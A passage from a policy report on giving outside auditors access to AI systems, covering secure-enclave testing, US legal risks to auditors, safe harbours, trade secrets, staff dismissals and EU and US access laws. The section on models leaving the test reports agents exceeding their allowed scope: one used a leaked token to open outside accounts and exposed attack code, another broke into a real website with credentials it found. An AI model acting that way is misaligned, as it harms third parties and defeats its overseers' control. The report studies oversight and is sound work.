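5. Both sides approve the test code. The enclave runs it, gives the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

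The fifth step is awkward if the code itself is secret. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets either side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the auditor can approve the developer's code without reading all of it.

OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute in 2024, using an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of public biology data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could read the test code but not the data.

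### The Gemini trial

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial that used real confidential material. AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety test, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

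The trial achieved the partners' main aim, which was to keep Gemini's weights hidden from AVERI and the questions hidden from Google (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Isaac, Messing and Lum expect the method to matter most for government and cybersecurity tests. The public did not learn how safe the model was, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

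Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead below 5 per cent, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip, and not from measurements in the trial. FlashProve's proofs would add far more overhead, though they don't require the same trust in hardware. Enclave tests so far have mainly taken people's time, for legal agreements and code review. Trask and colleagues don't put a price on that work, and AVERI took no payment for it.

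The protection was weaker than in the full design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source.

The most serious weakness was that Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. An enclave normally stays secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. AVERI also relied on Google's own service to confirm what software was running. Google had little to gain from cheating in a trial of a small model that was already public, but an audit that could delay a major release would need an independent check.

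The enclave also ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many. Spreading a model over several enclaves creates new risks, because the timing of messages between the chips could reveal information about the model. AVERI tested only Gemini's replies, so the trial doesn't show that an enclave can support an audit of a large model's internals.

NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data, and plans to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

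### When models leave the test

Lowering a model's safeguards creates a risk even if the auditor leaks nothing, because the model may attack something outside the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that this had happened at two of its outside testers.

The British institute asked agents to break into a simulated network. To measure their full ability, it turned off the filters against hacking and gave them internet access to download tools. It later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the set-up did not work.

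The agents had been told which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

Testers at Irregular, a cybersecurity company, told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real web domain, and a model broke into the real site and used login details it found there. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models considered attacking the real domain in only a small fraction of runs.

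In response, OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside testing, but the announcement included no finished rules. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies high-risk tests and decides on requests for internet access or lower safeguards. OpenAI also planned to set expectations for isolation, login details, monitoring and when to stop a test, and to clarify how testers should report incidents.

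The incidents are a good reason to isolate risky tests and give agents clearer instructions. They don't make a strong case for keeping testing in-house, since the Hugging Face breach began in one of OpenAI's own tests. METR said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### When security justifies a refusal

A developer has the strongest case for refusing access when an auditor asks to take away a copy of the weights. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the auditor can usually run the same tests on the developer's servers. A developer can also reasonably withhold a version of the model without safeguards from a tester who can't isolate it, at least until the tester fixes the problem or agrees to work on the developer's machines.

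The objection is much weaker for bulk material, such as chains of thought or training data. The developer can keep these on its own machines and limit what leaves. If it worries that an auditor's laptop is insecure, it can provide a secure one.

Short secrets are the hardest to protect because no technical control can make an auditor forget them. A developer can reasonably refuse to explain a new training method to an auditor who is measuring a fairness gap, because the method has little bearing on the result. But an auditor checking whether training penalised a chatbot for writing suspicious reasoning has to learn something about the training.

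Apollo Research points out that other industries accept the risk of leaks. Financial auditors see unpublished results, and chip factories handle designs from competing customers. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a leaked training method could help a competitor for much longer than a leaked profit figure, which loses most of its value once the company publishes its accounts.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of auditors. If each auditor with deep access has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 18 per cent with ten auditors. This favours giving deep access to a few well-protected teams and limited access to many others. It isn't a reason to exclude auditors altogether, especially if hundreds of the developer's own employees already know the secret.

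Security alone gives the lender little excuse to refuse, though trade-secret law may give a developer separate grounds. The lender has good reason not to email its past loan records to an auditor, because they contain incomes and addresses, but it can let the auditor run the calculation on the lender's computers and take away only four numbers, the number of applications and approvals in each group. The auditor would still need to check on site that no files were missing.

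## Legal obstacles to outside testing and to sharing information

An auditor who opens test accounts on a lender's website and submits invented applications is probably breaking the site's terms of service, which usually require true information. The lender could sue the auditor or close the accounts. A lender that wants to help with an audit has different legal problems, because the records the auditor needs contain customers' personal data and perhaps material that belongs to a supplier. Most court cases on both situations come from the United States.

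### Breaking the terms of service

A chatbot's terms typically forbid users to reverse engineer the service, collect its outputs automatically or get around its safeguards, and an auditor may need to do any of these things. Breaking such terms is normally a civil matter, but for years auditors also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If a website authorises only users who obey its terms, an auditor who breaks them by using a false name might be committing a crime.

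Christian Sandvig, who had compared methods of auditing platforms in 2014, challenged the Act in court with several other researchers. Two of them planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on recruitment sites to test for discrimination. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal district court held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Because this made the researchers' plans legal, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the US Constitution protects such research.

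The Supreme Court narrowed the Act a year later, in Van Buren v. United States. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It ruled that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that their motive doesn't matter. The majority compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

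An auditor who asks a public chatbot forbidden questions from their own account is using access the developer has given them. The law is less clear for an auditor who opens a second account after the developer bans the first. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a company had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it in writing to stop. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a contract or policy can make access unauthorized without a technical barrier.

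Auditors who test AI agents also have to worry that they might be held responsible for what the agents do. Techdirt's *9th circuit* page describes a Ninth Circuit ruling from the summer of 2026 that a person, not the AI agent, "accesses" a computer under the Act. It is difficult to work out which person. When agents leave a test and break into a real website, as happened at Irregular, the candidates could include the tester who wrote the instructions and the developer who supplied the model.

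Someone who doesn't violate the CFAA can still be sued for breach of contract. hiQ Labs, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, persuaded the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that it was probably not violating the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ settled by accepting a $500,000 judgment.

### Closed accounts and lawsuits

Facebook stopped an audit at New York University by shutting out the researchers. Volunteers for the university's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. It said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and it cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC replied publicly that the order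 did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook controlled the accounts and did not need to sue, so no court ruled on who was right.

In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) over reports about hate speech and misinformation on the platform. CCDH had scraped posts, which X said broke its terms of service. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the CFAA, according to Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported CCDH in the case.

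In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed the suit. X had sought damages for the advertisers it lost after CCDH published its reports. The judge decided that this loss came from what CCDH had published, not from how it had collected the posts. X's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also failed because X had not shown the kind of technical harm the Act covers.

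X appealed the dismissal, which stands unless the Ninth Circuit reverses it. At the hearing, one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

X also lost a scraping case against the data company Bright Data in 2024, partly on copyright grounds, as Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reports. The judge reasoned that X could not use its terms of service to control the copying of posts its users owned.

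These rulings make it harder for a company to win damages for embarrassing but accurate findings. They do not give auditors a general right to scrape. A company whose servers slowed down under an auditor's requests would have a stronger claim than X had. Even a nonprofit that wins may spend years in court first.

### Getting around a safeguard

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures, such as the encryption on a film, that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted too, so researchers feared that the rule might cover the safeguards on an AI system. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

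In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs from generative AI. According to the Federal Register notice (2024), they argued that section 1201 stopped them from getting past safeguards such as account authentication. Opponents replied that the request was too broad, that the researchers had not explained which safeguards they would circumvent, and that it was too early for an exemption covering such a new technology.

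The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, supported an exemption from section 1201. It thought the section did not apply to most of the planned research, but that certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed academics who said the law had discouraged their work.

The Register nevertheless recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Register found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not have solved them. A developer could still have closed a researcher's account. The decision applies for three years, until October 2027. A separate exemption for security research remains, but it requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner.

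The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the Copyright Office's reasoning good news because the office also said that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the office had too little evidence that the law deterred testing. HackerOne runs programmes that pay people to report software flaws, so it has an interest in wider protection. An auditor now seems fairly safe under section 1201 if they only write unusual prompts, but is not safe if they break through a login.

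### A promise not to punish research

Developers can remove some of these risks without a court ruling. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks them for two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close those people's accounts for the testing.

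| Risk to the auditor | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sues over its terms of service | Protects | No effect |
| The developer closes the account | No effect | Protects |
| A prosecutor brings hacking charges | Helps, because the developer has in effect permitted the access | Little effect |
| Someone else sues, such as the owner of a website that an agent broke into | No effect | No effect |

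A developer's promise also can't make criminal content legal. In the US, for example, a tester who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material may be committing a crime, even if the purpose is to test whether the model will produce it.

The value of a legal safe harbour depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues say the company should not have "sole discretion" over this. The promises Meta and Anthropic had made at the time gave them that discretion, which would let a company judge the motives of a researcher who had just embarrassed it.

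Critics object that a safe harbour would shelter bad actors. This objection is stronger against the technical promise than the legal one, because a researcher and a criminal may type exactly the same question. The legal promise doesn't protect someone who uses a chatbot's answers to build a weapon, because that person has not followed disclosure practices.

Suppose a developer flags 1,000 accounts for asking about weapons, and 20 of them belong to real researchers. All 20 say they are researchers, and so do half of the other 980, falsely. Only 20 of the 510 claims are then true, or about 4 per cent. The developer would restore hundreds of dangerous accounts if it believed every claim, but would shut out every auditor if it believed none.

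Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or giving banned researchers a transparent appeal. Advance approval addresses most of the objection because the developer no longer has to guess which researchers to trust. But it disadvantages independent testers without a university behind them, who may be the most likely to try something unexpected.

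### Reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. Software companies have long accepted reports of security holes, but many AI flaws, such as racial bias or bad medical advice, are not security holes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws. Researchers would fill in a standard report that gives the system's version and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them. A central body would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

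Sharing reports of flaws among developers matters because the same trick often works on several developers' models. In 2023, for example, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print text memorised in training, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. If a central body had passed on their report, other developers could have started checking their own models during that time.

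The objection about bad actors applies here too, since a report that lets a developer reproduce a flaw can also show others how to exploit it. Delaying publication helps only if the developer can fix the model before the report comes out.

Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. In 2024, Anthropic began inviting selected testers to look for ways around its safeguards and offered to pay for what they found. In 2025, OpenAI opened a similar programme for biological risks, open only to approved applicants who signed a nondisclosure agreement. Both programmes let outsiders attack a safeguard with permission, but they would not protect someone who tested either company's public chatbot for racial bias without asking first.

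### Trade secrets and the Loomis case

A developer could lose trade secret protection by sharing information with an auditor. US law protects a trade secret only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a lender gave its formula to an auditor who hadn't promised confidentiality, and the auditor published it, competitors could copy the formula and the lender might have no claim against them. A patent holder, by contrast, keeps the exclusive right to an invention after publishing it.

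Trade-secret law gives developers a strong reason to insist on a confidentiality agreement, but a much weaker reason to refuse an auditor who will sign one, because a secret shared under such an agreement keeps its legal protection. Trade-secret claims do the most harm when they stop the people affected by a system from examining it at all.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, the risk-scoring program that ProPublica studied in Florida, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, the program's developer, treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy kept him from checking whether his sentence rested on accurate information.

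In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument. It said that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge would have given the same sentence without the score. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as one factor among several, but required a written warning that the formula was secret and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

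Checking the inputs to a score is of little use without knowing how much weight each one carries. After a parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, he found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate his COMPAS score. He could prove the mistake but not how much it had raised his score, because the weight given to that answer was secret.

The secrecy also affected the Wisconsin judges. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, and noted that her colleagues had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

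ProPublica audited COMPAS as a whole without needing its formula. But the formula's secrecy prevented an individual defendant from showing that the program had misjudged him, and a warning to the judge does not test whether it had.

Developers have also used secrecy to resist disclosure to the public. The AI company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publicly describe their training data, arguing in part that the law would destroy its trade secrets. A district court refused to suspend the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The trade secret argument would be weaker against an audit, because competitors cannot read a file that a developer shows to one auditor.

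### Personal data

Facebook had good reason to fear sharing data with researchers. An academic had used a quiz app to collect information on as many as 87 million of its users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. After the scandal, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty. A company with that experience may understandably refuse honest researchers to avoid letting in a careless one. In the NYU case, however, the FTC said that its order allowed for research.

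European law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and allows sharing only the data necessary for the purpose. Data without names still count as personal if the recipient could reasonably work out whom they describe. Chatbot conversations are especially difficult to anonymize because users mention their illnesses, employers and relatives in the text itself.

Courts have found ways to manage this risk. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations for a copyright lawsuit, despite the company's objections about users' privacy. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a court order restricts what the publishers may do with the conversations. An auditor could agree to similar conditions in a contract, though a judge can punish a breach more severely than a developer can.

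Sometimes the law stops a company from collecting the data an audit needs. US rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages and a few other purposes. A lender's auditor may therefore have to estimate each applicant's group from their surname and address. Suppose 85 per cent of the people the auditor places in group 1 belong there, and 10 per cent of those placed in group 0 really belong to group 1. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the lender's decisions, then

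measured gap = (0.85 − 0.10) × true gap

A true gap of 8 points would look like 6. The measured gap may also be too large if the lender's model marks down certain postcodes and the auditor uses the same postcodes to guess race. More access to the model would not fix either problem. However, the lender could ask a sample of applicants to state their race voluntarily, under an exception for testing its own compliance.

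### Promises to suppliers, customers and staff

Contracts forbid developers from sharing some of the information they hold. A publisher may have licensed its archive on condition that no third party sees it, and a hospital may have bought a chatbot on condition that no outsider reads its staff's conversations. A developer that let an auditor read either would break its agreement with a party that never agreed to the audit, and could lose the publisher as a supplier.

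Contractual limits on sharing data are a weaker reason to refuse an auditor access when the contract is new, because a developer that expects audits can add a clause allowing confidential review. For existing contracts, it can ask the other party for consent. If neither works, the developer can run the auditor's tests on its own machines and release only the totals, provided the contract allows the developer itself to use the data that way.

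Confidentiality agreements with the auditor usually make sharing possible, though they often give the developer a right to redact the auditor's report. Confidentiality agreements with staff can hinder an audit, because an engineer who answers an auditor's questions is giving an outsider information they have promised to keep inside the company. Unless the developer says clearly what its staff may share, they have to judge each answer themselves, and the developer can disagree afterwards.

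### The OpenAI dismissals

This conflict may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to fire three members of its safety staff in autumn 2026. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

The investigation was already politically sensitive. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had asked OpenAI why METR and Redwood Research got data from only a limited period, and whether the company had refused any of their requests.

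Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

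Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three fired researchers wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

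OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not specified the information or policies involved.

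The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and the accounts may not fully conflict. An employee assigned to give an evaluator confidential information can break company rules by doing so, especially if the rules predate the evaluation. OpenAI may also have good reasons not to publish details about former employees. But without those details, the remaining staff can't tell which conversations with an evaluator would get them fired, and some may say as little as possible.

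The three also wrote that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, which was among the four assessors it announced in November. Apollo's assessors must report unplanned approaches from staff, which is consistent with the three's concern about reduced access, but nobody has shown that the dismissals led to this rule.

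OpenAI had already had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its official reason was largely that he had shared a brainstorming memo with outside researchers. According to the commentary *OpenAI #8*, he said the company told him he was fired rather than warned because of a separate memo about its security.

That June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Korbak, by contrast, was talking privately to an evaluator his employer had brought in.

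Since January 2026, California law has barred the largest developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an engineer who tells METR about the same danger depends on the developer's permission.

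## Laws and commitments that give auditors access

European law gives some auditors the right to see a company's records, while most American auditors have to negotiate for that access. A bill before Congress would create a similar right in the United States, where the White House has so far relied on voluntary promises. The rules differ most in who may demand access and in the consequences for a company that refuses.

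### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for platforms and search engines that reach at least 10 per cent of the EU population each month, or about 45 million people. Under Article 37, each of these services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company has to give the auditor all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions. The auditor must keep confidential information secret. If the auditor could not check something, they have to explain why in the report.

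The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. After ten consecutive years, the company has to find a new auditor. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a trial in which this arrangement made environmental auditors less accurate. A company that obstructs the audit can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

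The audits assess how well platforms meet their duties under the Digital Services Act, including those on illegal content and protecting children. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the resulting documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library that AI assistants can query.

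These audits will soon cover a chatbot, because the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The classification is odd, and the Act has no category for very large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, so OpenAI's first audit report is probably due around the end of 2027. The auditor could demand records on how ChatGPT protects minors, but it's much less clear that they could demand what they would need to look for a hidden objective.

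### Data for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives access to researchers whom the company did not choose. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read. For non-public data they have to go through a regulator:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, showing that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge.
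2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides whether to approve the application. For many American companies this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because sharing them would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative.
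4. The regulator has 15 days to decide on the platform's objection.

In the Facebook election studies, Meta could refuse a request for data and the academics could not appeal. Under Article 40, the regulator makes the final decision on a request unless a court overrules it. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, however, the right covers only research on systemic risks in the EU and on measures to reduce them.

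The procedure is also slow. Researchers could not use it until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules (a delegated act) took effect. The rules give the regulator up to 80 working days to decide on an application. If the platform then objects, about five months could pass before the researcher sees any data.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as data. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that neither the DSA nor the delegated act formally defines the word, and that platforms take advantage of this by offering only anonymised totals in ready-made datasets. A researcher who wants to read individual posts in context would learn little from them.

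The Commission has used its power to punish refusals. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made such access too burdensome. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out. Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027 for proper access, three years after the Commission opened its investigation.

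### The EU's power to test AI models

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, demand access to general-purpose AI models. The office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. It would normally start by asking the developer for documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office suspects a serious risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer then has to provide access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

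A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets. The Act's wording seems broad enough to cover a model's activations, although it does not mention them. An outside group such as METR gets access under these provisions only if the AI Office appoints it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides for routine outside testing. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to let independent evaluators test a new model before release, and to give them the "appropriate" access and 20 business days discussed earlier. A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception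 could matter a great deal while so few organisations do this work.

Signatories to the code also commit to giving some evaluators free access after release and to not retaliating against good-faith testing, which is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in another way.

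Different provisions apply to the lender, because the Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. National authorities will be able to demand the model's documentation and training data, but they can get the source code only if other ways of checking have failed. These provisions were supposed to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027.

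### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little an audit requirement can achieve without a right of access. Since 2023 it has forbidden employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

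The lender's approval rates of 62 and 70 per cent would give a ratio of 0.89. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the tool's vendor often holds the model and the data. The law gives the auditor no power to demand anything from either. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

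Even the data that auditors do get can hide one employer's disparity, because the city lets an employer rely on an audit that pools records from several employers, provided it contributed its own. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Nine of them select 50 per cent of both groups, while the tenth selects 50 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other. The ratio of the two groups' selection rates is 0.6 at the tenth employer, but all ten can publish the pooled ratio of 0.96.

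Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the city's rules cover only tools that largely replace human judgement, so an employer can decide that its own tool is exempt. Outsiders can't check that decision, and an employer with an embarrassing ratio has a good reason to claim the exemption.

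The city also did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years. When it reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. They also called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and three quarters of the calls did not reach the right place.

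Fines start at up to $500 per violation and rise to at most $1,500, with each day counted separately. A large employer that ignored the law for a year would risk fines of roughly half a million dollars for each violation, but only if the violation were detected.

### California and New York State

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they don't have to give any evaluators access. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble SB 53, and it also requires published policies and incident reports without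 giving auditors a right of access. Both states cap fines at $1 million per violation, except that New York allows up to $3 million for violations after the first.

Reporting duties affect auditors because they can't request records of an incident they haven't heard of. Goyal and colleagues argue that OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face breach. The law counts losing control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But this excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in.

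The point about the test is open to dispute, because the agents were working on security tasks and the evaluation was arguably designed to elicit hacking, not deception. Even so, a prosecutor would have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The injury requirement is harder to overcome, since agents could break into any number of companies without triggering the loss-of-control rule if nobody was injured.

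### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditors a legal right of access. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill would drop the requirement that someone be injured before loss of control counts as a critical safety incident, and would give developers 72 hours to report such an incident. It would also create two kinds of audit.

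| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety policy? | Are the policy and the safeguards good enough? |
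| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Safeguards | The developer may limit note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to work on its premises | Security rules must be reasonable and narrowly tailored |

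Refusing access would cost a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who had joined the scheme could also ask a court to order the developer to comply. A licensed verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access in its report.

Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could have ordered an assessment after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI would have had to give the verifier everything reasonably necessary, including access to staff and systems, instead of records bearing on seven agreed questions.

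The safeguards could still hinder an audit. METR's team needed AI agents to get through OpenAI's transcripts, and an auditor who is not allowed to copy files could use such agents only on the developer's machines. The bill's access clauses also don't mention computing power or a minimum number of queries, which can matter more than access to internals for a claim like the lender's.

Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so a lenient one might attract more clients. To discourage leniency, the bill puts a verifier's licence at risk if a model it approved turns out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent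 of the industry.

The bill has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, with no further action recorded by September. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which also included a form of third-party audit. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours.

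Even if the bill passed quickly, it would not require audits soon. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the department used all 180 days and then took three months to license that verifier, the deadline would fall about 21 months after the bill became law.

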